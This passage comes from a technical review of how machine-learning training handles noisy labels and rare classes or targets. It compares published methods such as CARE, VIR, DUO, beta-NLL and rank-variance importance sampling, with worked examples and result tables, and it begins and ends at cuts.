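| DOTA, 15 classes | 94.3 | 88.7 | 95.6 | 81.5 | 97.1 | 89.2 |
| DIOR, 20 classes | 88.7 | 86.9 | 91.8 | 84.5 | 90.5 | 87.5 |
| FGSC-23, 23 types of ship | 68.7 | 76.1 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 78.2 | 82.7 |

The lead over SADE on tail classes is about half a point on the first two datasets and almost seven points on the ship dataset. There, adding the epistemic weights raised overall accuracy from 72.3% to 76.6%, and softening the labels raised it further to 80.0%. Ding and colleagues do not compare the softened labels with ordinary label smoothing, which might give most of the same gain because the adaptive shares differ so little.

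The choice of σ matters little between 1 and 5, where accuracy ranged from 78.4% to 80.0%, a spread close to the sampling error for 825 test images. At σ = 6, accuracy fell to 74.6% because the weights of confidently classified images became too small.

### Stricter checks on rare labels

Raising the weight of a rare class is risky if many of its labels are wrong. In the earlier set of 1,000 street photographs, 49 of the 68 "ambulance" labels were on photographs of cars. Giving the two labels equal total weight multiplies the weight of each "ambulance" example by 932/68, or 13.7. Among photographs of cars, the weighted share labeled "ambulance" then rises from 5% to 42%.

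Correcting the labels first would be better, but the correction also has to account for class size. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) show this in *CARE* on a version of CIFAR-100 with half its labels wrong and class sizes that differ by up to a factor of ten. They trained the same network on several sets of labels using logit adjustment, which requires higher scores during training for classes with fewer labels. The first two corrections in the table apply the same rule to every class, with different settings. The last four columns give accuracy in percent.

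| Training labels | Share wrong | Head | Medium | Tail | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0% | 86.2 | 84.9 | 82.9 | 84.8 |
| Original noisy labels | 50% | 79.6 | 79.9 | 78.8 | 79.5 |
| Uniform correction, first setting | 24% | 80.6 | 79.7 | 78.2 | 79.6 |
| Uniform correction, second setting | 25% | 77.0 | 76.5 | 77.0 | 76.8 |
| CARE | 28% | 81.4 | 80.9 | 80.2 | 80.9 |

Uniform correction halves the number of wrong labels but barely improves accuracy, and in one case lowers it by 2.7 points. CARE leaves more wrong labels in place but achieves higher accuracy. Li and colleagues attribute this to the remaining errors in rare classes, which distort the class counts used in logit adjustment.

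CARE chooses a new label for each example by combining the given label with two predictions from CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts. One prediction comes from comparing the image with the class names, and the other from a classifier fine-tuned on the training set. In each pass through the data, each prediction adds support only to its K most probable classes. K is proportional to the number of examples in the class, so it is larger for head classes. Support accumulates over training, and the class with the most support becomes the new label.

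Suppose a photograph is labeled "ambulance". One model gives "van" a probability of 0.5, "ambulance" 0.3 and "car" 0.1, and a second model gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The given label always contributes 1 to "ambulance". With K = 1, the models contribute 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 to "van", so the label changes. With K = 3, both models also contribute to "ambulance", and CARE multiplies each model's contributions by the sum of its top three probabilities, 0.9. The totals are 1.45 for "ambulance" and 0.99 for "van", so the label stays. A label in a tail class therefore needs stronger agreement to be kept.

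In a second comparison on the same kind of data, CARE lowered the share of wrong labels from 36% to 18% in head classes and from 73% to 53% in tail classes. Tail accuracy rose from 72.3% to 77.3%, while head accuracy fell from 83.4% to 81.8%. The size of the tail gain is uncertain because training on the noisy labels gave a tail accuracy of 78.8% in the first comparison and 72.3% in the second.

Uniform correction does more harm as the imbalance grows. When class sizes differed by up to a factor of 100 and half the labels were wrong, logit adjustment alone scored 75.3%. Adding a uniform correction lowered this to 66.7%, and adding CARE raised it to 76.7%. In the same setting, a version of Cao and colleagues' regularisation scored 14.8% on a network without CLIP's pre-training, barely above the 14.2% that ordinary training scored. The gain was larger with milder imbalance and 10% of labels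 wrong, at 51.0% against 48.5%.

CARE adds little to logit adjustment on datasets with natural label errors. It raised accuracy from 83.7% to 84.1% on the most imbalanced set of food photographs and from 85.1% to 85.3% on 50 WebVision classes. When Li and colleagues tested the WebVision model on ImageNet images, CARE lowered accuracy from 84.3% to 83.8%.

### Rare targets in regression

In regression, some ranges of the target are rare. A set of face photographs may have hundreds of people aged 35 and only a few aged 90. Unlike with separate classes, though, a model can learn about a rare age from photographs of people of neighbouring ages.

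*Variational Imbalanced Regression* (Wang and Wang, 2023) describes a method, VIR, that calculates the mean and spread of the network's features at each age and smooths these statistics across nearby ages. VIR then shifts and rescales each photograph's features to match the smoothed statistics, so photographs of people aged 88 or 92 influence the features of the few photographs of 90-year-olds.

The second step changes how much evidence each photograph provides. For each photograph, the network predicts a number of imaginary observations n. VIR multiplies n by 1/√p̃, where p̃ is the smoothed frequency of the person's age, and combines the result with a fixed prior. The predicted variance is

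β/(ν(α − 1))

where ν and α both grow with the adjusted count and β is a measure of spread. Suppose n is 2, the prior contributes 1 to ν and 2 to α, and β is 6. Without the adjustment, ν and α are both 3 and the variance is 1. If the adjustment multiplies n by 4, ν becomes 9, α becomes 6 and the variance falls to 0.13. An error on a rare age then costs more, so training puts more effort into the prediction there.

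Smoothing also keeps the weights from becoming extreme. Wang and Wang prove an error bound for weights of 1/p̃, where p̃ is the smoothed frequency of an age range (the method itself uses the square root). The bound has a bias term and a variance term. For each age range, the bias term is proportional to |1 − p/p̃|, where p is the true frequency, and the variance term grows with 1/p̃². If p is 0.001 and smoothing makes p̃ 0.004 instead, the bias term for that range rises from 0 to 0.75, while the range's contribution to the sum inside the variance term falls by a factor of 16.

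On AgeDB, a collection of face photographs, VIR lowered the average error for ages with fewer than 20 training examples from 13.7 years with ordinary training to 9.5. An ensemble did not help; its error was 13.9 years. On the larger IMDB-WIKI collection, VIR lowered the error on rare ages from 26.3 years to 21.0. It also lowered the error over all ages on both collections, and it gave better uncertainty estimates for rare ages than the other methods tested.

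Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Homoscedasticity*, examine why the Gaussian negative log-likelihood (NLL) works poorly for rare targets. Suppose a network misses the age of a 90-year-old by 20 years and predicts a variance of 4, which gives a loss of 50.7. Raising the variance to 400 reduces the loss to 3.5 without improving the age estimate. Halving the error afterwards would reduce the loss by at most another 0.7.

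The network can therefore end up predicting a high variance for rare ages. An error of 20 years then produces a gradient of only 0.05 on the mean. The same effect applies to common ages, but they have many examples whose gradients point in the same direction.

The remedy of Zhou and colleagues, DUO, trains the mean with the loss

½(1 + wσ)r²

where r is the error, σ is the predicted standard deviation and w is larger for rarer ages. Training treats σ as a constant here, so the network cannot lower this loss by changing it. A separate NLL term, which treats the mean as a constant, trains the variance. Uncertainty now raises the weight of an example, the reverse of inverse-variance weighting.

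This makes DUO sensitive to wrong labels. If σ matches the size of the error and w is 0.1, an error of 2 years has a pull of 2.4 and an error of 30 years has a pull of 120. The larger error has 50 times the pull of the smaller one, compared with 15 times under squared error and one fifteenth under the NLL. A mistyped age in a rare range would therefore have a lot of influence. Zhou and colleagues did not test DUO with added label errors.

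A second part of DUO moves the features of faces closer together when their age distributions overlap. For ages 70 and 80, the overlap is 0.04 if both standard deviations are 2 years and 0.88 if both are 10 years. Uncertain examples therefore share features across a wider range of ages.

The table gives the average error on rare targets. In AAV2, a dataset of virus proteins, the target is a measure of activity. The method in the third column adjusts the weights for smoothed label frequency and does not use uncertainty.

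| Dataset | Squared error | Smoothed frequency weights | DUO without feature sharing | Full DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-WIKI | 25.5 | 22.8 | 23.3 | 22.9 |
| AgeDB | 13.4 | 11.5 | 10.8 | 9.9 |
| AAV2 | 7.4 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.1 |

DUO clearly improves on squared error, but frequency weights alone achieve most of that gain on AAV2 and a slightly larger gain on IMDB-WIKI. On common ages in AgeDB, DUO raises the error from 6.7 to 7.0 years.

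VIR has the lower reported error on rare ages in both face collections, but the experiments in the two papers differ, so the results do not settle which regression method is better. RankSim, an earlier method that appears in both papers, has an error of 9.7 years on rare AgeDB ages according to Wang and Wang and 14.6 according to Zhou and colleagues. That gap is larger than most of the differences between methods in either paper.

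### When to give uncertain examples less weight

Giving uncertain examples less weight works best when the noise is in common classes and accuracy on rare ones matters little. Cao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 accuracies, in percent, show the trade-off. GCE is generalised cross-entropy, INCV is the filter described above, and the last column uses MW-Net's weights.

| Class sizes | Classes tested | Ordinary training | GCE | INCV | Learned weights |
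|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | noisy | 68.6 | 62.6 | 76.7 | 75.0 |
| Noisy classes 10 times rarer | noisy and rare | 52.9 | 48.2 | 48.9 | 55.4 |
| Noisy classes 100 times rarer | noisy and rare | 18.9 | 14.1 | 25.8 | 35.6 |
| Clean classes 100 times rarer | noisy and common | 60.4 | 71.2 | 68.3 | 65.0 |
| Clean classes 100 times rarer | clean and rare | 7.9 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 13.5 |

When the clean classes were 100 times rarer, GCE gained 11 points on the noisy common classes and lost two thirds of the already poor accuracy on the rare ones. Average accuracy can hide this loss. With four noisy and six rare classes, the average over all ten rose from 28.9% to 30.0%, even though the network had almost stopped recognising the rare ones. The loss would be even harder to see if the test set had the same mix of classes as the training set.

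For noisy rare classes, the results depend on the method and the degree of imbalance. INCV lost four points when these classes were ten times rarer and gained seven when they were 100 times rarer. Learned weights helped in every row, probably because the held-out examples show which way to adjust the weights. Cao and colleagues' regularisation did even better, with 26.1% on the clean rare classes in the last row.

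Without held-out examples, low weights are easiest to justify when the noise has a known cause, such as blur, and there are plenty of similar examples. In the first table, giving the blurred cars less weight would lose little, because 1,000 of them remain. The unusual ambulance has only two photographs, so reducing their weight at all makes it harder to learn.

Comparing each example only with others with the same label keeps the tail from shrinking. Sun and colleagues recovered most of their lost accuracy by choosing equal numbers of low-loss examples from each class. But this method also requires a rough estimate of each class's error rate. If all 50 mislabelled examples in the filtering case carry the tail label, half of that class's labels are wrong. Dropping the same 11.5% from every class would then leave at least 38 of the 50 errors.

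## How reweighting destabilises training

Inverse-variance weighting works when a high variance indicates noisy labels. But a network that predicts its own variances also predicts high variances for examples it has not fitted yet, and their low weights can then stop it from ever fitting them. Seitzer and colleagues described this feedback loop in 2022. Even when the variances are correct, updates become erratic if a few examples carry most of the weight, and training can diverge at a learning rate that would be safe with equal weights.

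### The feedback loop

Under the Gaussian negative log-likelihood (NLL), an error of r produces a gradient of magnitude r/v on the predicted mean, where v is the predicted variance. Suppose v has settled at the squared error, as it tends to during training. An error of 0.01 then has v = 0.0001 and a gradient of 100, while an error of 0.3 has v = 0.09 and a gradient of 3.3. If the loss were half the squared error, the gradients would be 0.01 and 0.3. The NLL therefore reverses the order, giving the larger error a thirtieth of the smaller error's gradient.

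If the network happens to fit one region even slightly better than the rest, v falls there and the weights rise, so the next updates improve that region further. Elsewhere the errors stay large, v stays high and the weights stay low. In the example above, the well-fitted point ends up with 900 times the weight of the other.

Seitzer and colleagues demonstrated the loop by fitting a sine curve with an amplitude of 0.4 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, which should be easy. A network trained with squared error reached the best possible fit in about 100,000 updates, but one trained with the NLL still fitted part of the curve badly after 10 million. They tried other random seeds and optimisers, and no NLL run got its root-mean-square error below 0.1, ten times the standard deviation of the noise.

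The noise is the same everywhere on this curve, so the correct weights are equal, and every difference in weight came from the network's misfit. The NLL is lowest at the true curve, but gradient descent fails to reach it.

The network first learns roughly the best straight line and sets the predicted variance v to match the remaining errors. It can stay in this state for a long time because the errors above and below the line cancel. Eventually chance differences between batches upset this balance, and the network starts to fit the curve at the left end. By then the weighting hinders it from fitting the rest. The effect is equivalent to reducing the probability of drawing a point from the unfitted region from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000.

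The neglected examples may be the ones that matter most. In a task of predicting how an object slides, the NLL network fitted the easy cases very precisely and assigned high variance to many of the others. Seitzer and colleagues found that these other cases captured the physical interactions the model most needed to learn.

Reweighting can also stop a network from fitting rare examples. Stirn and colleagues generated 498 noisy points in the middle of a range and added one noise-free point on each side. The NLL network quickly fitted the middle points, but it missed the point on the far right badly and raised its predicted variance there. It never fitted that point, although a network trained with squared error fitted both isolated points. Like the rare ages in imbalanced regression, the far-right point lost its influence, even though its label had no noise.

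### Beta-NLL

The remedy of Seitzer and colleagues, beta-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by a power of its predicted variance:

L = [v^β] × (½ log v + r²/(2v))

The square brackets mark a factor that training treats as a constant when it computes gradients. The derivatives are then those of the NLL multiplied by v^β:

∂L/∂μ = −r/v^(1−β)

∂L/∂v = (v − r²)/(2v^(2−β))

The weight of an example is now 1/v^(1−β) instead of 1/v. With β = 0 this is the NLL, and with β = 1 the mean gets the same gradient as under squared error. If v matches the squared error, the pull of an error is |r|^(2β−1), which gives these values for the two errors above:

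| β | Pull of an error of 0.01 | Pull of an error of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (NLL) | 100 | 3.3 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 1 (squared error) | 0.01 | 0.3 |

At β = 0.5, every error has a pull of 1, so a region no longer gains influence just because the network fits it well.

v^β must be treated as a constant. Otherwise, with β = 1, the loss would be ½v log v + r²/2, which is lowest at v = 0.37 whatever the error, so the variance output would not reflect the data.

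When the variances are correct, β = 0.5 loses some of the benefit of full inverse-variance weighting, though often not much. For the ten age guesses in the first section, nine with variance 1 and one with variance 100, the mean has variance 0.121 with weights of 1/√v, 0.111 with full inverse-variance weights and 1.09 with equal weights. The loss is larger if one guess is nearly exact. With one variance of 0.0001 and nine of 1, the mean has variance 0.0008 with weights of 1/√v, compared with 0.0001 with full inverse-variance weights.

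The table shows test errors on two robot simulations and five UCI datasets from a standard collection of small regression problems. Units differ between rows.

| Dataset | NLL | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding object | 0.0192 | 0.0064 | 0.0074 | 0.0068 |
| Robot arm moving an object | 0.00163 | 0.00096 | 0.00102 | 0.00103 |
| Concrete | 6.08 | 5.61 | 5.55 | 4.96 |
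| Energy | 2.25 | 1.12 | 1.54 | 0.92 |
| Naval | 0.0021 | 0.0006 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Superconductivity | 13.87 | 13.02 | 13.42 | 12.48 |
| Yacht | 1.22 | 2.35 | 2.08 | 0.78 |

Beta-NLL with β = 0.5 cut the NLL's error by two thirds on the sliding object and by 40% on the robot arm. It also beat squared error by 7% on the robot arm, which is more than the spread between runs. On the UCI data, however, squared error was best or statistically tied for best on all 12 datasets, compared with seven for β = 0.5 and five for the NLL. Squared error was also slightly better at predicting depth in indoor photographs. Beta-NLL therefore mostly recovers accuracy lost by training with the NLL. Its advantage over squared error is that it also produces a variance. None of these tests added wrong labels, so they do not show how much protection against label noise beta-NLL retains.

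The Student-t loss, which accounts for uncertainty about the variance, gave better likelihoods than beta-NLL on both robot tasks but less accurate means. Its error on the sliding object was 0.0155.

Training with the standard NLL for longer, or picking the best of several runs, does not seem to be an adequate substitute for beta-NLL. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) describes a test on Kin8nm, a robot-arm dataset, that took a smooth contraction in variance as a sign of stability, with an R² of 1 for a perfectly regular contraction. The standard NLL scored 0.16. Picking the best of ten runs raised this to 0.58 and training for 2,000 passes raised it to 0.51, while beta-NLL with β = 0.5 reached 0.95.

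Some evidence suggests that predicting a variance can also improve the mean. *Halo* (2026), a forecasting paper, reports better point forecasts from networks that also predict a variance, and uses beta-NLL for its Gaussian version. This agrees with the robot-arm result but not with most of the UCI results.

### Shielding the mean from the variance

With β = 1, the mean gets the same gradient as under squared error, but its error on the energy dataset was 1.54, against 0.92 with squared error. A likely reason is that the mean and variance outputs share most of their layers, which the variance's gradient also changes.

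Stirn and colleagues removed this influence too. Their method multiplies the mean's gradient by v, which turns −r/v into −r, and blocks the variance's gradient from reaching the shared layers. The variance output therefore uses the features learned for the mean. Given the same starting parameters and random seed, each update to the mean is identical to the update in a network with no variance output. They call such a model faithful, and prove that its mean is exactly as accurate as the simpler network's.

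They tested each change separately. Errors here are in standard deviations of the label.

| Dataset | Squared error | NLL | Rescaled gradient only | Blocked gradient only | Both changes | Beta-NLL, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.265 | 0.315 | 0.293 | 0.294 | 0.265 | 0.269 |
| Energy | 0.160 | 0.193 | 0.195 | 0.193 | 0.160 | 0.182 |
| Naval | 0.025 | 0.533 | 0.207 | 0.581 | 0.025 | 0.159 |
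| Yacht | 0.023 | 0.657 | 0.135 | 0.454 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

On the naval data, the NLL leaves 28% of the variance in the labels unexplained, and squared error leaves 0.06%. Neither change is enough alone. The yacht results contradict those of Seitzer and colleagues, who found that β = 0.5 did worse than the NLL. The yacht dataset has only 308 examples, and the two experiments used different networks, so neither ranking is very reliable.

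The faithful method also had the best or equal-best calibration on eight of the 11 UCI datasets. It is a good way to get a variance without making the mean less accurate. But it does this by giving every example equal weight, so it offers no protection against noisy labels. Stirn and colleagues acknowledge that its mean can never be more accurate than that of the network without a variance output.

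In one experiment on predicting how well a gene-silencing system works from RNA sequences, beta-NLL with β = 0.5 lowered the error from 0.294 to 0.286. The measurement noise varied with the sequence, so weighting ought to help. It is not clear that weighting caused the improvement, though, because the error fell by about the same amount (0.279 to 0.272) on measurements averaged over several repeats, which contain less noise.

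Jordahn and colleagues also point out that features learned only for the mean may not support good variance predictions. Both methods are still common baselines, for example in *CAAL* (2026), which applies them to atmospheric data.

Another remedy is to have the network predict η₁ = μ/v and η₂ = −1/(2v) instead of μ and v. The derivative of the NLL with respect to η₁ is μ − y, where y is the label, which has no division by v. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) compares the two versions on a simple dataset. Away from the data, the standard network's variance collapsed, while the alternative's stayed roughly constant. A constant variance is a more sensible failure, but one small test does not show that the alternative avoids the feedback loop.

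### Very uneven weights

The feedback loop cannot occur with known variances, because they don't change when the network fits badly. Known variances can still make gradients noisier if they are very uneven. If the examples' gradients are independent and each has variance s², their average with weights wᵢ has variance s² × Σwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)², which is s² divided by the effective sample size. If one example in a batch of 128 has weight 100 and the rest have weight 1, the effective sample size is 5.1, so the gradient is about as noisy as one from an equally weighted batch of five.

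Large weights also limit the learning rate. For a single prediction with a squared-error loss of weight w, one gradient step with learning rate η changes an error of r to (1 − ηw)r. The error shrinks only if ηw is below 2. A label with variance 0.0001 has a weight of 10,000, so the learning rate has to stay below 0.0002. At half that limit, an example with variance 1 needs about 6,900 steps to halve its error. The limit is less exact in a real network, which shares parameters between examples and averages gradients over a batch. Still, a learning rate too high for the largest weights is a plausible reason why plain inverse-variance weighting diverged in Mai and colleagues' most uneven age test.

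Weights can be wrong even when the effective sample size is large. In *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World*, Thomas, Denault and colleagues (2026) drew 200 numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, then weighted them to represent a population with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The correct weights gave an effective sample size of 115 and a typical error of 0.07 in the mean. Weights estimated by a classifier gave a similar effective sample size, 103, but a typical error of 1.11, which was worse than the 1.02 without weights.

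### Rank variance and the sampler that collapsed

Some methods weight examples unevenly as a side effect of choosing which ones to train on. Importance sampling draws some examples more often than others and multiplies each example's gradient by the inverse of its relative sampling frequency. This keeps the average update the same as in ordinary training, but an example drawn a tenth as often as another gets ten times its weight.

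The usual choice is to favour examples with large gradients, which makes updates less noisy when the labels are clean. Wrong labels also tend to produce large gradients. Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026), in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, looked for a score that would be low for wrong labels and high for informative examples. They train three small networks for 20 passes through the noisy data. Each network ranks all the examples by loss, from near 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. Two scores come from an example's three ranks:

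- DR-IS is the variance of the ranks.
- Total rank variance (TRV) is ρ̄(1 − ρ̄), where ρ̄ is the mean rank.

A wrong label is usually among the hardest for every network, so its ranks barely differ. A correct example near the boundary between classes may be easy for one network and hard for another. TRV equals DR-IS plus the average of ρ(1 − ρ) over the networks, by the same law that splits predictive variance into epistemic and aleatoric parts. These three illustrative cases show how the scores differ:

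| Example | Ranks | DR-IS | TRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label near the boundary | 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.042 | 0.249 |
| Wrong label | 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.020 |
| Wrong label that fools one network | 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.139 |

DR-IS is high for the last example and TRV is not, so TRV is better for deciding which examples to discard. The variance of the losses themselves would not work, because losses of 8, 10 and 12 vary a lot even though all three networks may rank the example as the hardest. In one test, 53% of the labels were wrong in the quarter of examples with the highest loss variance, compared with 7% in the quarter with the highest DR-IS.

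For sampling, Horváth and colleagues add ξ times the average score to each score, so that every example has some chance of selection. With their default of ξ = 0.1, no weight can exceed 1 + 1/ξ, or 11. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent. "Hardest" means they put the wrong labels on the examples with the largest gradients in a separate network.

| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Sampling by gradient size | Sampling by TRV | Sampling by DR-IS |
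|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7 | 90.8 | 93.6 | 92.5 |
| 10%, random | 87.8 | 89.3 | 89.2 | 90.4 |
| 25%, random | 77.7 | 86.0 | 79.9 | 87.0 |
| 10%, hardest | 86.6 | 10.0 | 87.5 | 89.3 |
| 25%, hardest | 74.9 | 10.0 | 76.0 | 84.5 |

DR-IS lowers accuracy by 1.2 points on clean data and raises it by 2.6 to 9.6 points when some labels are wrong. Stopping ordinary training at its best point, chosen on the test set, would have achieved much of this gain, with 84.8% and 81.6% accuracy in the two settings with 25% wrong labels. On the noisiest human labels for CIFAR-10, DR-IS raised accuracy from 63.7% to 76.1%, but stopping ordinary training at its best point gave 77.0%.

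DR-IS has the same average update as ordinary training, so it is surprising that it helps at all. Horváth and colleagues suggest that memorising a wrong label takes repeated exposure, and that a few large updates do less harm than many small ones. In the last row, ordinary training fitted 94% of the wrong labels and DR-IS fitted 15%. But the number of exposures cannot be the whole explanation, because sampling by gradient size visited random wrong labels 2.5 to 5.9 times as often as ordinary training did and still fitted fewer than 5% of them.

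Sampling examples with wrong labels less often raises their weights. If they are sampled half as often as usual, their average weight must be at least 2. In the last row, their average weight was 4.5, and the average over all examples was 2.8. This reduces the effective sample size of a batch of 128 to 46 (128/2.8). Early in training, the average squared size of a step is also about 2.8 times that of ordinary training, and the largest learning rate that still reduces the loss on average shrinks by the same factor.

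At a learning rate of 0.1, one of three DR-IS runs collapsed when a different network determined which labels to corrupt, and another collapsed with 40% wrong labels, both during the first pass through the data. Accuracy never rose above 10.2%, which is about chance level, and the loss stayed near 2.30, the value for equal probabilities on all ten classes. Ordinary training and sampling by TRV never collapsed.

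Horváth and colleagues then raised the learning rate gradually, from 0.02 in the first pass to 0.1 in the fifth. With this warm-up, all nine runs in three settings converged, and the accuracy of runs that had already worked without it changed by less than half a point. DR-IS beat ordinary training with the same warm-up by 9.7, 9.6 and 14.9 points. If a third of the runs in the two fragile settings would normally collapse, all six would converge by chance about 9% of the time. The timing of the collapses makes the explanation more convincing than that probability alone would.

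The large weights only keep the average update equal to that of ordinary training, which includes the wrong labels. Dropping them would remove the instability and reduce the total influence of wrong labels. Horváth and colleagues did not test this, but they did test discarding examples. Training on the quarter of the data with the highest TRV, for the same number of steps, gave 85.9% in the setting of the last row, compared with 74.7% for a random quarter. The TRV result is slightly better than that of DR-IS sampling and involves no large weights. On clean data, selecting by TRV scored 1.4 points lower than selecting at random.

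### What the safeguards cost

Clipping limits how far weights can differ. Varying the constant ξ shows the trade-off, because a larger ξ means a lower maximum weight. These results are for 25% wrong labels on the hardest examples, without warm-up:

| ξ | Maximum weight | Effective size of a batch of 128 | Wrong labels fitted | Accuracy | Collapsed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 98 | 58% | 76.1 | 0 of 3 |
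| 0.3 | 4.3 | 71 | 31% | 80.9 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 46 | 15% | 84.5 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.03 | 34 | 28 | 7% | 71.0 | 1 of 3 |

The last row excludes the collapsed run, and one of the remaining two runs reached only 59.5%. With a maximum weight of 2, training is stable, but accuracy is only slightly better than the 74.9% from ordinary training.

For a network that predicts variances, the equivalent is a floor or ceiling on v. In the opening example, a floor of 0.01 would reduce the pull of the small error from 100 to 1, below the 3.3 of the large one. Labels with noise variance below 0.01 would then get no more weight than labels at 0.01. A ceiling limits how much the network can downweight examples it has not fitted yet, but it also limits the downweighting of wrong labels. An age label that is 30 years too high has a pull of 0.03 at v = 900, but 1.2 if v is capped at 25.

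*SNAP-UQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) combines a floor with a penalty on the size of log v in networks for microcontrollers. The penalty pulls both high and low variances towards 1, which makes the weights more equal.

Some limits on weights are too loose to have much effect. Thomas and colleagues recommend clipping extreme weights, for example by keeping their logarithms between −10 and 10. One training example can still have 485 million times the weight of another within that range.

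Mai and colleagues' batch rule normalises the weights within each batch, which limits the size of updates. This does not change the effective sample size, because a factor shared by every weight cancels in the formula. It also weakens the protection against noise, since a batch with only bad labels gets the same total weight as one with only good labels. The problem grows as batches get smaller, and with one example per batch the weighting disappears.

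Tempering raises each weight to a power below 1. Beta-NLL tempers weights with the power 1 − β. At β = 0.5, a label with a noise variance of 100 gets a tenth of the weight of a label with variance 1, rather than a hundredth, so noisy labels have more influence. In the simulation by Thomas and colleagues, a power of 0.75 raised the effective sample size from 103 to 116 and cut the typical error in the mean from 1.11 to 0.95, but the bias worsened from −0.10 to −0.16. On Norwegian prostate cancer records, tempering appeared to help with small samples but not with large ones.

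Delayed weighting first trains the mean with equal weights, as Nix and Weigend did. Jordahn and colleagues describe a later version that follows this phase by alternating between training the mean and the variance. The user must choose how long the first phase lasts. If it is too short, the feedback loop can still start, and if it is too long, the network may memorise wrong labels while they have full weight. In the CIFAR-10 runs of Horváth and colleagues, ordinary training memorised wrong labels mostly late, as the learning rate fell, so weighting can be delayed somewhat before most of this memorisation happens.

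## Networks that can fit every training label

A large network that trains for long enough can fit every training label exactly, including the wrong ones. Researchers call this interpolation, and it makes variance weighting fail in both regression and classification. In regression, the predicted variances shrink towards zero and the weights grow without limit. In classification, fixed weights gradually stop affecting the predictions.

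### Variances that shrink to zero

The derivative of the Gaussian negative log-likelihood (NLL) with respect to the predicted variance v is (v − r²)/(2v²), where r is the error. Once the network fits a label exactly, r is zero and the derivative is 1/(2v), which is always positive. Gradient descent therefore keeps lowering the variance, and does so faster as v shrinks, since the derivative rises from 0.5 at v = 1 to 50 at v = 0.01. If the network outputs log v instead, the derivative with respect to log v is a constant ½, so the variance shrinks more steadily but still approaches zero.

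The weight 1/v grows as the variance v falls. In the single-prediction example from the previous section, a gradient step reduced the error only if the learning rate times the weight was below 2. With a weight of 1/v, this product exceeds 2 once v drops below half the learning rate, and small errors then grow. Any fixed learning rate therefore eventually becomes too large if the variance keeps falling toward zero.

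The variance also no longer shows which labels are wrong, and it makes the network far too confident on new inputs. If the network predicts v = 0.0001 for a new face and misses the age by 3 years, the loss is about 45,000.

### Fitting noise or explaining signal away

Penalising large parameters can prevent the collapse, but a penalty in the wrong place causes the opposite failure. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, mapped what happens at different strengths. They trained one network to predict the mean and a separate one to predict the precision 1/v, which is also the example weight. The training objective was

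ρ × NLL + (1 − ρ) × [γ‖θ‖² + (1 − γ)‖φ‖²]

where ‖θ‖² and ‖φ‖² are the sums of squared parameters in the mean and precision networks. A higher ρ puts more emphasis on fitting the data, and a higher γ shifts the penalty from the precision network to the mean network. Both lie between 0 and 1, so a square grid covers every combination.

The grid contains five regimes. The last column below follows from the weight being 1/v.

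| Regime | Where it occurs | Predicted mean | Predicted variance | Example weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the data | Low ρ | Constant | Constant | Equal |
| Explains signal as noise | Higher ρ, most of the penalty on the mean | Nearly flat | Follows the spread around the flat mean | Low wherever the signal is far from its average |
| Fits noise with the mean | ρ near 1, or little penalty on the mean | Passes through nearly every label | Close to zero | Enormous |
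| Fits each error with the variance | Little penalty on the precision | Misses many labels | Matches each squared error | About 1/r² |
| Stable | A narrow region in between | Follows the main trend | Follows the noise | Close to inverse-variance weights |

A small change in the penalties turns a nearly flat mean, which leaves the signal to be explained as noise, into one that fits the noise by passing through almost every label.

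A toy calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the labels are +1 for half the inputs and −1 for the other half, and the network predicts +c and −c. A flat mean has c = 0, and a perfect fit has c = 1. Let the penalty be αc², and let v always match the squared error (1 − c)². Up to a constant, the loss is then

log(1 − c) + αc²

Training starts at c = 0. With α = 2.1, it stops at c = 0.39. With α = 1.9, c rises all the way to 1 because the feedback loop between the fit and the weight overwhelms the penalty. If the loss were half the squared error, lowering α from 2.1 to 1.9 would move c only from 0.19 to 0.21.

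The pattern was similar for simulated curves, four small regression datasets and a climate simulation. It does not seem to depend on the network either. Wong-Toi and colleagues found the same regimes when they replaced both networks with arbitrary smooth functions, penalised how steeply these functions changed, and solved the resulting equations numerically.

A follow-up paper, *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2025), reports that when networks were trained with the same penalties but different starting parameters, some overfitted and others underfitted. The smooth-function version gave almost the same solution every time, so the differences come from training the networks.

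The follow-up also proves that both functions need a penalty when the mean can fit the labels exactly. With no penalty, the best mean has zero error and the best variance equals the squared error, so the best variance is zero, which the model does not allow. Penalising only the mean does not help, because even a heavily penalised mean may hit one label exactly, and an unpenalised precision can then grow without limit at that point.

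In this theory, the proof that a solution exists requires an upper limit on the precision as well as the two penalties. Without that limit, the mean could pass through every label with a finite penalty, while a precision that is the same everywhere would have no slope to penalise and could grow forever. In practice, this is a reason to set a minimum variance as well as using penalties.

In these equations, the effective smoothing penalty on the mean is inversely proportional to the density of the data, so a region with a tenth as many examples gets ten times the penalty. The model is therefore more likely to treat a real pattern among rare examples as noise.

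Searching the whole grid takes a lot of compute. Wong-Toi and colleagues suggest searching only the diagonal where ρ = 1 − γ, which should always cross the stable region. Along this line, the precision penalty grows relative to the penalty on the mean as the overall penalty weakens. At ρ = 0.99, it is 99 times as large.

The table compares this search with beta-NLL, which tempers the weights. It gives the mean squared error of the predicted mean, and the mean squared difference between the predicted standard deviation and the actual size of the error.

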